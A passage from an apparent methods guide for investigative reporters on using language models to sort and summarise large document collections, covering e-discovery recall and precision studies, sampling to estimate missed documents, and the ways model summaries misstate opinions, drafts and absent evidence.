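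The same investigation showed that a model can miss misconduct the records don't describe, however the prompt is worded. ProPublica and the Tribune reported on a therapist whom several former patients accused of sexual abuse. The agency's public records on him mentioned touching but never disclosed that the accusations were sexual, and a 2016 document described the contact as "non-sexual". A model that correctly applied a standard of "sexual misconduct" to those records would have set them aside. The Tribune learned of the case after asking the public to share their experiences with health care providers. Company files have the same problem when staff write in guarded language, so investigators should use interviews to help write the standard.

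The New York Times has built the method into Cheatsheet, a tool that looks like a spreadsheet. A reporter loads documents or text into rows and picks a tested "recipe", such as classifying, summarising or extracting quotations, and the software adds a column of results. *Inside The New York Times's A.I. toolkit* (Nguyen, 2025) explains that the software marks every AI-generated column as needing verification. According to the paper's own award entry, *The New York Times's A.I. Toolkit for Investigative Journalism* (Online Journalism Awards), reporters used Cheatsheet to score more than six million words of Donald Trump's speeches for themes such as rambling, fixation and profanity, then narrowed the results to a small set of checked examples. The entry also describes how reporters used AI to map themes in more than 3,000 pages of a person's conversations with ChatGPT.

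Nguyen also warns that a prompt that works on five articles may fail on the next 50. To check AI-written summaries of its articles, the Times turned its editors' instincts into an explicit scoring guide. Software applies the guide to every summary, and editors review a random sample. A newsroom could use the same combination on a trove of documents.

None of these newsroom cases used a company's internal records. The grants and disciplinary files came from government, Trump's speeches were public, and the ChatGPT conversations were a user's own. The cases show that reporters can run the method and check its output, but government forms and speeches are more uniform than a company's email. None of the newsrooms published a recall figure.

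### A test on 1,600 company documents

Lawyers have published better measurements, using company records. In *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, Keeling, Mangum and two colleagues at the US law firm Redgrave ran aiR for Review on a sample of 1,600 emails and attachments. The sample came from a closed matter in which a company had answered a regulator's subpoena, and lawyers had already labelled the company's emails, attachments and working papers by hand. The researchers understood that the tool used a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which is far behind current models.

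They began with the original reviewers' protocol, lightly edited, and tried it on 50 documents. The tool was treating common industry terms as proof that a document was responsive, so they revised the wording. After a second trial of 50 they made another change, because the tool was relying too heavily on a single keyword. Then they ran it on all 1,600, which took about 35 minutes. Two lawyers who had led the original review divided the documents between them and labelled each one afresh, under instructions not to defer to the tool or to the earlier labels. The final version of the study, in the Journal of Technology Law & Policy, gives these counts:

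| Tool's label | Documents | Responsive | Not responsive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 554 | 469 | 85 |
| Borderline | 368 | 69 | 299 |
| Not relevant | 600 | 10 | 590 |
| Junk | 62 | 2 | 60 |
| Error | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Total | 1,600 | 559 | 1,041 |

If only the documents labelled relevant count as found, recall was 83.9 percent and precision 84.7 percent. An earlier excerpt of the study gave recall as 89 percent, but the final figure is preferable because the counts behind it are public. Counting the borderline documents as well raised recall to 96.2 percent but cut precision to 58.4 percent.

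Of the 90 documents that the tool missed, it had labelled 69 borderline and failed to process another nine. If someone had read all 384 documents that were labelled borderline or failed to process, and judged them correctly, recall would have reached about 98 percent. An investigator with limited time should read these two groups before sampling the rest.

Precision would probably be lower on a leak, because more than a third of the sample was responsive and the share in most troves is much smaller. The tool wrongly flagged 85 of the 1,041 irrelevant documents, or about 8 percent. At the same error rates, in a trove of 100,000 documents of which 2,000 were responsive, it would find about 1,680 of those and wrongly flag about 8,000 others, for a precision of about 17 percent. The tool might do better in practice, because much of a real trove is obviously irrelevant, but a reporter would probably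 still have to read many false hits.

Only one lawyer labelled each document in the final check, so the study cannot show how often two experts would have disagreed. Redgrave, which uses such tools in its clients' cases, also has an interest in courts accepting them.

Sorting the largest collections can be slow. At a rate of 1,600 documents in 35 minutes, the opioid archive's 6.6 million would take about 100 days, although a provider can process many more at once for a large customer. Most investigators will narrow the collection first, as Emory's team did, but then the model can't sort any documents that the first filter drops.

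### Why sorting by issue was harder

Keeling and colleagues also asked the tool to tag the same 1,600 documents for the ten issues that the original reviewers had used most. The tool and the reviewers disagreed about at least one tag on 380 documents. A fresh review of these supported the tool's tags entirely on 167 documents, the reviewers' tags entirely on 126, and some of each on the other 87. The percentages here come from the study's detailed counts for three issues, because two of its printed recall figures and one precision figure do not match those counts.

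| Issue | Tagged by tool | Correct | Wrong | Missed | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93 | 17 | 76 | 0 | 100% | 18% |
| 3 | 100 | 64 | 36 | 8 | 89% | 64% |
| 8 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 11 | 82% | 100% |

Issue 1 covered only the year 2023. The tool read the text of each document but not its metadata, so it could not reliably identify a document's year and tagged documents from other years too. Emory found the same weakness. The tool did well on issues that required a subtle reading of the content, and worse on those that depended on a date or combined conditions, such as naming a company and also discussing a topic.

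The model is best used only for the part of the sorting that requires reading. A filter can select the documents from 2023, and a keyword search can find the company's name in all its spellings. If the date affects a document's meaning, the investigator can add it to the top of the text, along with the author and original folder.

Human reviewers also made many mistakes when tagging issues. They had tagged 101 documents for issue 8, and the lawyers rejected 43 of those tags on a second look. The recall figures for issues are less reliable than the one for the whole review, because the lawyers re-examined only the disagreements. If the tool and the reviewers had both missed a document, nobody would have noticed.

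### Labels that change between runs

The same model with the same instructions can label a document differently from one run to the next, because it normally picks each word with some randomness. Ahmadia and colleagues report minor variations between runs in current review tools. Setting the model to always choose the most likely word reduces the variation, and they say that tools set up this way label documents more consistently than teams of human reviewers do.

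An investigator can measure how consistently a model labels documents by running the same instructions twice on the same sample. If 20 labels in 1,000 change, about 2,000 would change in a trove of 100,000. That matters little to a reporter who will read every flagged document, but a published story should not give a count of 212 memos if another run would have found 198. People should read the documents whose labels change, since these are likely to be close calls. Agreement between runs does not show that a label is right, because a model without access to the documents' dates, for example, can make the same mistake every time.

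Some failures also change between runs. In the 1,600-document study, 26 documents produced errors on the first run. A second run fixed ten of them and a third fixed none. In one case the tool had produced a quotation that was not in the document. Nine of the 16 documents that still failed were responsive, a higher share than in the whole sample. The numbers are small, but they are a good reason not to treat failed files as irrelevant.

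### Long files and files without text

Before the study began, Keeling and colleagues removed files with no extracted text, less than 0.05 KB of text, or more than 150 KB (roughly 25,000 words). This removed about 6 percent of the documents, including many working papers but few emails. The recall figure of 83.9 percent does not cover the removed documents.

Many newer models can read a much longer file whole. Otherwise, the investigator can split the file, label each part and flag the whole file if any part qualifies. This increases false hits. If the model wrongly flags 1 percent of parts and the errors are independent, a report split into 50 parts has about a 40 percent chance of a false flag. The investigator should therefore store the label and quotation for each part, so that a person can go straight to the passage.

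The remaining working papers were harder still, and the researchers gave up on the issue instructions after trying them on a sample. Many of the papers were templates, and the tool had difficulty telling the printed form from what someone had written in it. Ticked boxes did not appear in the extracted text, so a completed safety checklist would look the same as a blank one. The tool could not open linked supporting documents. The software had also stored each paper's explanatory cover page as a separate file, and the tool assessed every file separately.

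The researchers point out that joining each cover page to its paper before the run would have solved that last problem. Emails should likewise be joined to their attachments, because a spreadsheet of pharmacy orders may look routine until the reader sees the message it came with. For forms and charts, a model that can read images should work from a picture of the page. If some files remain unread, any claim about what the trove does not contain must be limited to the files that were read.

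## Estimating what a review missed

Reading the documents a model has flagged reveals its false hits but not the documents it missed. To estimate how much it missed, a person has to read a random sample of the whole collection and compare the results with the model's. A useful example is the comparison on 45,004 documents from the Mallinckrodt opioid archive, which the last section mentioned for its demanding legal standard. Redgrave published it in June 2026, and two critics reanalysed the data four months later.

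### A random thousand

Redgrave ran two reviews of the same documents. In one, a lawyer wrote instructions for Relativity's aiR for Review, and the tool labelled every document. In the other, Cimplifi supplied a team of 24 people, mainly junior contract lawyers, who used Relativity's older active-learning software. It shows reviewers the documents most likely to be responsive first, and updates its ranking as it learns from their labels. The reviewers did not know they were part of a study, according to Cimplifi's *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026).

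An expert who had seen neither set of results then labelled a random sample of 1,000 documents and found 73 responsive. The estimated richness of the collection is therefore 7.3 percent, or about 3,300 responsive documents. Because the sample is random, the share of those 73 that a review found is a fair estimate of its recall on the whole collection.

Redgrave reported its results as percentages. The counts below are a reconstruction from those percentages:

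| In the sample of 1,000 | aiR | Team with active learning |
|---|---|---|
| Responsive and flagged | 64 | 47 |
| Responsive but missed | 9 | 26 |
| Not responsive but flagged | 160 | 73 |
| Not responsive and set aside | 767 | 854 |

aiR's recall was therefore 64 of 73, or 87.7 percent, and its precision 64 of 224, or 28.6 percent. The team's recall was 47 of 73, or 64.4 percent, and its precision 47 of 120, or 39.2 percent. Reaching aiR's recall figure means counting the documents it labelled marginal or failed to process as flagged.

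Elusion is the share of the set-aside documents that were responsive. It was about 1 percent for aiR (9 of 776) and about 3 percent for the team (26 of 880). Low elusion can make a review look better than it is when few documents in the collection are responsive. A program that flagged nothing would have an elusion of only 7.3 percent, the share of responsive documents in the whole collection. The team's set-aside pile was about 40 percent as rich in responsive documents as the unsorted collection. Each sampled document represents 45 in the collection, so the team missed roughly 1,170 responsive documents and aiR roughly 400.

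### How far to trust the sample

Another random sample of 1,000 documents would have given slightly different figures. A 95 percent confidence interval is a range that accounts for this variation. If someone drew many samples and computed a range from each, about 95 percent of the ranges would contain the true value.

| | aiR | Team with active learning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 87.7% (77.9 to 94.2) | 64.4% (52.3 to 75.3) |
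| Precision | 28.6% (22.8 to 35.0) | 39.2% (30.4 to 48.4) |

The two recall ranges do not overlap, so chance in sampling is unlikely to explain the gap. The precision ranges overlap slightly, so that difference is less certain.

The recall ranges are wide because they rest on only 73 responsive documents. Halving their width would take about four times as many, which means reading about 4,000 documents instead of 1,000. A sample of 1,000 is about as informative for a collection of four million documents as for one of 45,004, if the same share is responsive. But if only 1 percent were responsive, the sample would contain about ten responsive documents. A review that caught nine of them would have an estimated recall of 90 percent, with a range from about 55 to almost 100.

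A confidence interval accounts only for random sampling error, not for documents an expert mislabeled or files that were never collected. Butler (2026), in *When tools aren't enough*, writes that many lawyers rely on vendors to supply and interpret these figures, and so may not notice a worrying one. Courts often resist an opponent's request to see the figures unless there is evidence of a specific gap in the production, according to WilmerHale's *Old Rules, New Tools* (2026).

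### Eighteen hours against 1,123

The aiR review took about 18 hours of a lawyer's time, compared with about 1,123 hours over seven business days for the team. Relativity's *Putting Gen AI to the Test*, the page where the company distributes the study, advertises this as a 98 percent reduction in review hours.

The two figures cover different amounts of work. The team had read every document it proposed to hand over, while aiR would have left about 10,000 flagged documents unread, of which about seven in ten were not responsive. The team reviewed 30 to 40 documents an hour, depending on whether its hours include the time spent on the 10,595 documents it coded after the main review. At that pace, reading aiR's flagged documents would take another 250 to 330 hours, and the saving would then still be 70 to 75 percent.

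Relativity sells both tools in the comparison, Redgrave advises companies on discovery, and Cimplifi sells document review that uses AI. The study still had safeguards: the expert worked blind, the documents are public, and Cameron notes that Redgrave counted close calls against the AI. But the instructions for aiR remain confidential, so nobody else can repeat that half of the experiment. Relativity (2026) has since given the name aiR to its whole platform, so a later claim about "Relativity aiR" may not be about the tool in this study.

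### Two different tasks

Gordon Cormack and Maura Grossman of the University of Waterloo obtained the data from Redgrave and published their reanalysis in October. They also have a stake in the result, because they invented continuous active learning, a rival method that they tested on the same documents. They argue in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (2026) that 88 and 64 percent are not comparable, mainly because people had the final say in only one of the reviews.

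The older software had put 97 percent of the expert's responsive documents in front of the team, which is 71 of the 73. The reviewers then rejected 24 of those. Nearly all the documents that the team review missed were therefore ones that a person had read and judged not responsive. aiR's flags faced no such second judgement. Cormack and Grossman calculated recall for both tools on each version of the task:

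| Who makes the final decision | aiR | Older active-learning software |
|---|---|---|
| The tool | 88% | 97% |
| The first-pass reviewers | about 60% | 64% |

Cormack and Grossman conclude that aiR is comparable to the older software, not superior. This is a convincing criticism of the headline, because no tool could have scored much above 65 percent with these reviewers making the final decision, but it is less convincing as a verdict on aiR. The older software reached 97 percent recall by queuing 34,409 of the 45,004 documents. Handing over all of those would have meant a precision of about 9 percent, which Cormack and Grossman themselves say courts would probably consider disproportionate. aiR flagged fewer than a third as many documents. If reviewers had checked those, recall would have been only a few percentage points lower than with the older software, a difference well within the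 sampling error, and they would have been spared most of the reading.

The reviewers' rejections also explain why the team's own quality check reported that the team had caught 100 percent of the responsive material, when the expert's sample put the figure at 64 percent. According to Cameron, the standard check cannot detect documents that reviewers wrongly rejected. Those documents drop out of the production, and the software is trained on the mistakes. Very few responsive documents were left among those the software had never shown to anyone, so a check confined to that pile would find almost nothing wrong. An investigator should therefore sample everything the process set aside, including documents that people rejected.

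How much human checking lowers recall varies a great deal. In 2020 Keeling and colleagues argued that having lawyers check the results of predictive coding raised precision from 80.7 to 96.4 percent with little loss of recall. Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *Reaffirming the Superiority of Human Attorneys in Legal Document Review*, found an error in the calculation and put precision after checking at 89.3 percent, with recall falling from 75 to 71.7 percent. That is a drop of about three points, compared with about 33 in the opioid case.

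People's impressions of their own thoroughness are an even worse guide. *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) describes a 1985 experiment by David Blair and M.E. Maron in which skilled paralegals searched a case file until they believed they had found 75 percent of the relevant documents. On average, they had found 20 percent.

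### How often reviewers disagree

Recall and precision measure agreement with whoever labelled the sample, and another qualified person might have labelled it differently. Researchers measure how closely two people's labels agree using overlap, also known as the Jaccard index. This is the number of documents both people mark responsive, divided by the number that at least one of them does.

Redgrave's first-pass reviewers eventually labelled the whole collection. In the sample, they marked about 124 documents responsive and the expert marked 73. Both marked about 48 of the 149 documents that at least one of them had marked, an overlap of 0.322. (These counts are also reconstructed from the published rates.) The reviewers rejected 34 percent of the documents the expert marked responsive, and the expert rejected 61 percent of those the reviewers accepted.

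| Who labelled the same documents | Overlap |
|---|---|
| The expert and the first-pass reviewers | 0.322 |
| The expert and aiR, counting marginal documents and errors as responsive | 0.275 |
| The expert and aiR, counting only clearly responsive documents | 0.421 |
| Two professional teams, on documents from the Verizon–MCI merger | 0.281 |
| Each of those teams and the company's original reviewers | 0.163 and 0.158 |
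| One state archivist, labelling the same documents twice | 0.602 to 0.806 |

The low figure for the opioid documents is thus fairly ordinary. Cormack and Grossman think that disagreement between the labellers explains most of the difference between the two reviews. Their table also shows that aiR, on its stricter setting, agreed with the expert more closely than the reviewers did, but the sample contains too few responsive documents to support a strong conclusion.

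The choice of expert can change a score by more than the choice of tool. In the merger study, one team had a recall of 77 percent and a precision of 61 percent when a senior lawyer settled its disagreements with the other team. When the researchers compared the same labels with the documents the company had originally given the Justice Department, recall was 49 percent and precision was 20 percent. The first comparison somewhat overstates the team's accuracy, because it treats every label both teams agreed on as correct.

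After the blind labelling, Redgrave showed its expert 151 documents that he had marked not responsive but aiR had flagged, along with the tool's reasons and quotations. He changed ten to responsive and six to borderline. If the ten changes were right, he had originally missed at least 10 of 83 responsive documents, about 12 percent. aiR's recall would rise to 74 of 83, or 89 percent, and its precision to 33 percent.

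Keeling presents this as evidence that the tool can help experts, and notes that the expert stood by most of his decisions. Cameron objects that nobody checked whether the tool's reasoning had corrected the expert or only persuaded him. Redgrave also didn't test whether the tool's reasoning could lead the expert to reject a document he had marked responsive. A second expert could have settled Cameron's question by labelling the disputed documents blind, mixed in with others on which the first expert and the tool had agreed.

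An investigator can copy that design with little effort. Two people label the sample separately, without seeing the model's labels or reasons, and then discuss the documents they disagree on. If the overlap between their labels is low, the written standard is probably too vague, and no recall figure based on it will be reliable.

### An older method with 2,000 labels

Cormack and Grossman also tested whether the generative tool was necessary. They used scalable continuous active learning (S-CAL), a method they published in 2016. It picks a weighted random sample of documents for people to label, trains a simple classifier on the labels and ranks the whole collection. It also uses the sample to estimate recall and precision at each possible cut-off.

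They trained it on 2,000 of the first-pass reviewers' labels, leaving out the 1,000 documents that the expert had labelled, and repeated the process 20 times. On average it came close to aiR at both of the tool's settings, and the differences were within sampling error. At the cut-off where it estimated recall and precision to be equal, its overlap with the expert was 0.361, slightly higher than that of the reviewers whose labels had trained it. Learning from many people's labels may reduce the effect of some individual mistakes.

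The time and money required are harder to compare. At the team's pace, 2,000 labels would take 50 to 65 hours for each new question, more than the 18 hours aiR needed. But S-CAL took eight seconds to train and run on ordinary hardware, after the software spent less than an hour converting the documents to numbers. Relativity would not tell Cormack and Grossman how much aiR costs beyond the allowance in a subscription.

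Because S-CAL ranks documents, it also lets the investigator set the cutoff anywhere, including low enough to find every responsive document, though that brings in many false hits. aiR sorts documents into a few categories, which left two practical cutoffs in this study. For a newsroom with a confidential leak, the bigger advantage of S-CAL is probably that Cormack and Grossman built their version from open-source code, so it can run on a machine with no network connection.

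All this evidence comes from one set of documents and one attempt at writing instructions. Cormack and Grossman add that the opioid litigation is so famous that results on these files may not carry over to an obscure company. This probably matters more for a generative model, whose training data may include text about Mallinckrodt, than for a classifier trained only on its 2,000 labels. Redgrave helped Cormack and Grossman understand the data but does not appear to have published a reply to their conclusions.

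### How many documents to read before reporting "none"

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* that checking only the documents a filter flagged cannot put a useful limit on what it missed, so someone has to read documents from the set-aside pile. They also show that the reading needed to rule out a given number of missed documents grows in proportion to the size of that pile, and that no method of checking can do fundamentally better.

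Suppose that a model sets aside 100,000 documents, and that a person reads a random sample of them and finds nothing responsive. The sample has to be this large before the person can be 95 percent confident:

| To rule out at least this many missed documents | Documents to read, with no hits |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 300 |
| 100 | about 2,950 |
| 10 | about 25,900 |
| 1 | 95,000 |

A few days of reading can support the claim that a company rarely discussed a hazard, but a reporter would have to read almost all the records to show that it never did. Short of that, the reporter can honestly say only that a search found no such document, and describe the search.

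Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also insist that the investigator finalize the filter before anyone looks at the sample. An investigator who later rewrites the filter's instructions to catch a missed memo must therefore draw a new sample.

Sampling the flagged and set-aside documents separately is often more efficient. Say that a model flags 10,000 documents and sets aside 35,000. A person reads 200 of the flagged documents and finds 57 responsive, which suggests about 2,850 in that pile. They also read 1,000 of the set-aside documents and find 12 responsive, which suggests the model missed about 420. Estimated recall is 2,850 out of 3,270, or 87 percent. Most of the uncertainty comes from the set-aside sample, because the true number of missed documents could be anywhere from about 220 to 730. Extra reading time should therefore go to the set-aside pile.

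### When responsive documents are rare

Redgrave's paper describes 7.3 percent as a low richness, but a reporter looking for evidence of a cover-up may be after one document in a thousand. aiR wrongly flagged 160 of the 927 irrelevant documents in the sample, a false-alarm rate of about 17 percent. If that rate and the tool's recall stayed the same, precision would depend entirely on richness:

| Richness | Precision |
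|---|---|
| 20% | 56% |
| 7.3% | 29% |
| 1% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% |

In a million files with 1,000 responsive ones, aiR would find about 877 of them and wrongly flag about 172,000 others, so only one flag in 200 would be right. Reading all the flagged files at the team's pace would take about 5,000 hours.

The false-alarm rate would probably be lower on a company's full files, because the 45,004 documents are a small, non-random part of a collection of 1.4 million, and Keeling says that Redgrave chose them to be difficult. But even at a rate of 1 percent, only about 8 percent of the flags would be right, and the rate would have to fall to about 0.1 percent for nearly half of them to be right.

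Recall is also harder to estimate when responsive documents are rare. aiR would have missed 123 responsive documents among the roughly 827,000 it set aside. A person who read 3,000 of the set-aside documents would probably find none of the 123, and could report with 95 percent confidence that elusion was below 0.1 percent. But 0.1 percent of 827,000 is about 830 documents, so the same result would be consistent with recall as low as 51 percent. A report that gives elusion should also estimate how many responsive documents the review found.

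Cormack and Grossman argue that low richness need not ruin precision, and point to a 2009 test that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran on 836,165 Enron emails and attachments. Cormack's team at Waterloo took on four mock discovery requests, and a company called H5 took on another. Two of Waterloo's requests, about the company's financial forecasts and a type of commodity deal, concerned only about 0.3 percent of the documents. On the forecasts, recall was 86.5 percent and precision 69.2 percent. On the deals, the figures were 77.8 and 91.2 percent. (These come from Grossman and Cormack's 2011 article, since the 2026 paper seems to have swapped two of the numbers.)

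Much of the high precision came from people, who had read every document that Waterloo handed over, so it is not evidence that software alone can be so precise. Comparing it with the precision of aiR's flags, which people had not checked, has the same flaw that Cormack and Grossman found in Redgrave's headline.

The more useful result is that people read less than 1 percent of the collection each time, 4,369 documents for the forecasts and 6,145 for the deals. Between a third and just under half of what they read was responsive. The Waterloo team searched for good examples first, had the software rank the rest, and then read from the top of the ranking. Each of the four requests took about 30 hours. They were for documents on a subject, which is easier to judge than whether a memo shows reckless disregard of federal rules, so a harder standard would take longer.

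An investigator looking for rare documents can copy the approach. People read from the top of a ranked list until responsive documents become scarce, and a language model applying a strict standard can thin out the list first. The documents it removes join the set-aside pile, so someone has to sample them too.

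## How models misstate what documents say

Even when a model finds the right memo, it may misreport what the memo says. Invented names and figures are the best-known errors, and checking the file usually exposes them. When the subject is a company's conduct, smaller changes of meaning can do more damage. A summary may present an engineer's suspicion as proof that the company knew of a fault, or a proposal as a decision. These changes can be easy to miss, because most of the summary's words may come from the file and a reporter who already suspects the company is unlikely to question the result.

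### Forty answers about TikTok

Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, measured these errors on a job that a reporter might really give a chatbot. (Hagar and Diakopoulos also ran the laptop test of open-weight models.) They collected 300 documents about the US attempt to ban TikTok: 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and five academic papers. Then they asked five questions, from broad to narrow:

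1. What are the main arguments for a ban?
2. What do the five most comprehensive documents discuss?
3. What did the court cases argue about executive orders and national threats?
4. How do the Supreme Court's ruling and a Washington Post article about the case compare?
5. What arguments for a ban appear in that ruling, point by point, with testimony, data and page numbers?

Three tools answered each question using 10, 100 or 300 of the documents. ChatGPT, running GPT-5, retrieved passages from uploaded files. Gemini 2.5 Pro read everything at once, about 923,000 tokens for the full set. Google's NotebookLM retrieved passages and attached citations to its answers. ChatGPT accepted at most 100 documents, so it was not tested on 300.

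| Tool | Answers | Answers with a hallucination | Average number in those answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 10 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Gemini | 15 | 6 | 4 |
| NotebookLM | 15 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 40 | 12 | |

The paper is inconsistent about the first two rows. Its methods section lists 10 answers for ChatGPT and 15 for Gemini, but its results section reverses these numbers. The table follows the methods section, which fits the 100-document limit and the paper's other figures. These rows imply about 36 hallucinations, so the five that the paper rates as most severe would be 14 percent, as it reports. The rate for both tools is 40 percent either way.

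Most of the errors were interpretations that the documents did not support. Few were invented names or numbers, although several involved made-up quotations. The tools described an article as "written for a general audience" when nothing in it indicated that. They also dropped the source of a claim, turning a senator's opinion at a hearing into a plain statement about TikTok's dangers. In one of the worst cases, ChatGPT described the TikTok ban as retaliation for Chinese policy, an idea absent from the document it cited.

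The fourth question caused the most trouble. ChatGPT and Gemini both hallucinated on it at every collection size, which accounts for five of their ten faulty answers. The question named the two documents it was about, and both were in every sample, so the difficulty was not in finding the files.

One author did all the coding, and nobody checked it independently. That matters because judging whether a paraphrase overreaches is partly subjective. The sample is also too small to rank the tools. Two faulty answers in 15 are consistent with a true rate from about 2 to 40 percent, so NotebookLM's advantage may be due to chance.

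### A newer model on meeting transcripts

Hagar's team tested versions from mid-2025. In *Evaluation-as-Search*, Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues (2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5.2-chat, and two older ones, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, on transcripts of 20 meetings, which resemble company records more closely than news articles do. Their system wrote questions that a participant might ask, learned which kinds caused errors, and asked more of those. A separate model, which saw only the transcript, question and answer, scored each answer for faithfulness and completeness.

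GPT-5.2-chat gave deficient answers to 5.2 percent of the questions, compared with 10.1 percent for GPT-4.1 and 15.3 percent for the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. These rates are not comparable with the 30 percent in the TikTok study, because each question concerned a single transcript and the scoring was different. They also include answers that left something out. But the gap between the models suggests that better models make fewer of these mistakes.

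Overconfident paraphrase made up 27 percent of all failures across the three models, unjustified claims about quantity 17 percent, and remarks credited to the wrong speaker 16 percent. GPT-5.2-chat was particularly prone to inventing action items, listing tasks that nobody at the meeting had agreed to do. In an investigation, an invented action item is false evidence that the company decided something. GPT-5.2-chat also did worse on informal product-design meetings (7.0 percent) than on parliamentary sessions (3.4 percent), and most of what companies record is informal.

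### Invented quotations

A named employee may sue over a false quotation. In February 2026 the technology site Ars Technica retracted an article because it contained invented quotations, and then dismissed the reporter, Benj Edwards. According to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* (2026), Edwards had tried to use an AI tool to extract exact quotations from a blog post by an engineer, Scott Shambaugh. The tool refused because the post discussed harassment, so Edwards pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why. He ended up with a paraphrase of Shambaugh's words and published it as quotation without checking it against the post.

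A model can get a document's wording wrong even when it has the full text, as ChatGPT did with the post. Akselrad and Proctor warn that the risk is greater when the document was only in the model's training data. On a famous subject such as tobacco, a model may add a partly recalled line from a memo that is not in the collection.

### Opinions, drafts and lone voices

Suppose that a company makes gas heaters with a valve called the V2. These two emails and their summaries are invented:

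| Email | Faulty summary |
|---|---|
| Dana Reyes, regional sales, to Tom Okafor, March 3: "I honestly think the V2 is causing the leaks. Nobody here wants to be the one to tell customers." | In March the company knew that the V2 was causing leaks and chose not to tell customers. |
| Priya Nair, product safety, to Tom Okafor, April 11: "Draft plan attached. Option B would keep the V2 on sale until stock runs out. Legal hasn't seen it yet, so please don't forward." | In April the company decided to keep selling the V2 until stock ran out, and hid the plan from its lawyers. |

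The first summary presents Reyes's opinion as fact. Reyes, a salesperson, thought the valve was to blame but may have had no way of knowing. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), a classification of errors in summaries of conversations, calls this viewpoint distortion, in which the narrator assumes that whatever a speaker claimed is true or really happened. The email is good evidence of what Reyes believed on March 3. Lawsuits often depend on what a company knew, so the investigator would also need to find out whether an engineer had reached the same conclusion and whom Reyes told.

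The same summary also turns one employee into "the company". By "nobody here" Reyes probably meant the regional sales office, and being reluctant to break bad news is different from choosing to conceal it. Models seem prone to widening claims this way. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared 4,900 model-written summaries with the scientific texts they summarised. In a direct comparison, the models' summaries had nearly five times the odds of overgeneralising that human-written ones had. This is only a parallel, because the ten models in the study have since been replaced and a scientific paper is not an email. But newer models in the study tended to do worse than older ones, so the problem may not fade on its own.

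The second summary presents a draft as a decision. Option B was one of at least two proposals, and nothing in the email shows that anyone chose it. Company files are full of plans that were never carried out, so this error can easily lead a model to describe a scandal that never happened. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) includes a checklist for grading summaries of conversations, under which a summary fails if it presents suggestions or tentative plans as firm decisions. Another check looks for summaries that attribute one member's judgement to the whole group.

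People also readily accept interpretations in summaries, as the history of that checklist shows. One revision relaxed the tests for faithfulness and causal claims because the human annotators had accepted summaries that ended with a plausible interpretation. A later revision required that the conversation support such interpretations.

An accurate summary of the first email would be that Reyes, a regional salesperson, told a colleague that the V2 was probably causing the leaks and that nobody in the office wanted to tell customers. This is longer and less exciting, and a model asked for one line per document has little room for it. If the model leaves out the qualifications, they are hard to recover, because errors in separate reports carry over when a model merges them into the final brief.

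### Guesses about intent and audience

The second summary also contains a guess about motive. Nair asked Okafor not to forward a plan that the lawyers had not yet seen. Nair may have wanted to hide it, but people also hold back drafts to keep half-finished ideas from spreading. The word "yet" also suggests that the lawyers were going to see it.

Models sometimes guess at a document's intended audience, and in a company's files such a guess can change who seems responsible. In the TikTok study, one kind of unsupported comment was that a filing was "intended for legal practitioners". If a model describes a test report as "prepared for senior management", a reader will conclude that senior managers knew the results, even though the report may never have left the laboratory. The names on the email the report was attached to, or the minutes of a meeting where it was discussed, are evidence of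 who saw it.

The investigator's own question can prompt such guesses. Someone who asks "Why did the company hide the leaks?" has assumed that it hid them, and a model will often supply a reason. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested eight systems that answer legal questions from retrieved passages. The systems hallucinated at high rates on questions handwritten by legal experts that contained a false assumption. They used GPT-5 and older models, and the questions concerned European privacy law and a national civil code, so the exact rates may not carry over to company emails. It is still safer to ask what the documents show about how the company handled the leaks.

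### "No document shows"

A search for leak tests on the V2 valve might return 20 documents, none of which mentions one. A model may then report that the company never tested the valve for leaks, when the search shows only that those 20 documents don't mention a test. A firm "no" requires complete records that cover the whole question. For example, a complete file of the company's 2024 tests would not show whether it tested the valve in 2023.

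Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, tested whether models can tell these situations apart. They wrote pairs of questions in which the listed facts were the same and the queried item was missing from both lists. In one version the list covered everything the question asked about, so "no" was the right answer. In the other it did not, so the right answer was "unknown". With no special instructions, the models wrongly answered "no" in many of the cases where the answer was unknown:

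| Model | Wrongly answered "no" | Wrongly answered "unknown" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 22% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41% | 12% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 76% | 1% |

Models had the most trouble when nothing stated that a list was partial and they had to infer it from the type of source. In the four setups that Min and colleagues compared in detail, the models recognised at most 28 percent of these lists as partial. The same conditions apply in an ordinary document search, where the model receives a few passages and isn't told what the software left out.

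Instructions to be careful did not solve the problem. Telling Claude Haiku 4.5 to answer "unknown" when in doubt cut its false "no" answers to 12 percent, but the model then wrongly answered "unknown" in 22 percent of the cases where the list was complete. On partial lists of titles from real conference proceedings, stating the rule plainly lowered its share of correct answers from 20 to 3 percent.

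All three models are small, and larger ones may do better. But even a model that reasoned perfectly could not tell that a search was incomplete if nothing in its input showed it. The investigator knows how the search worked and can estimate from a sample how much it missed, so they have to decide whether an answer of "none" is justified.

### Why a citation can be real and the claim unsupported

A citation establishes only that a passage exists, so a summary with citations can still misstate what the documents say. A sentence in a summary usually makes several claims, and the cited passage may support only some of them. The faulty summary of Reyes's email could include the exact quotation "the V2 is causing the leaks", and a program that searched the file for those words would find them. The summary would still be wrong because the quotation leaves out "I honestly think". *Legal LLM Hallucination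 Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) makes a similar argument about court filings: a lawyer can cite a real source for a proposition that the source does not support.

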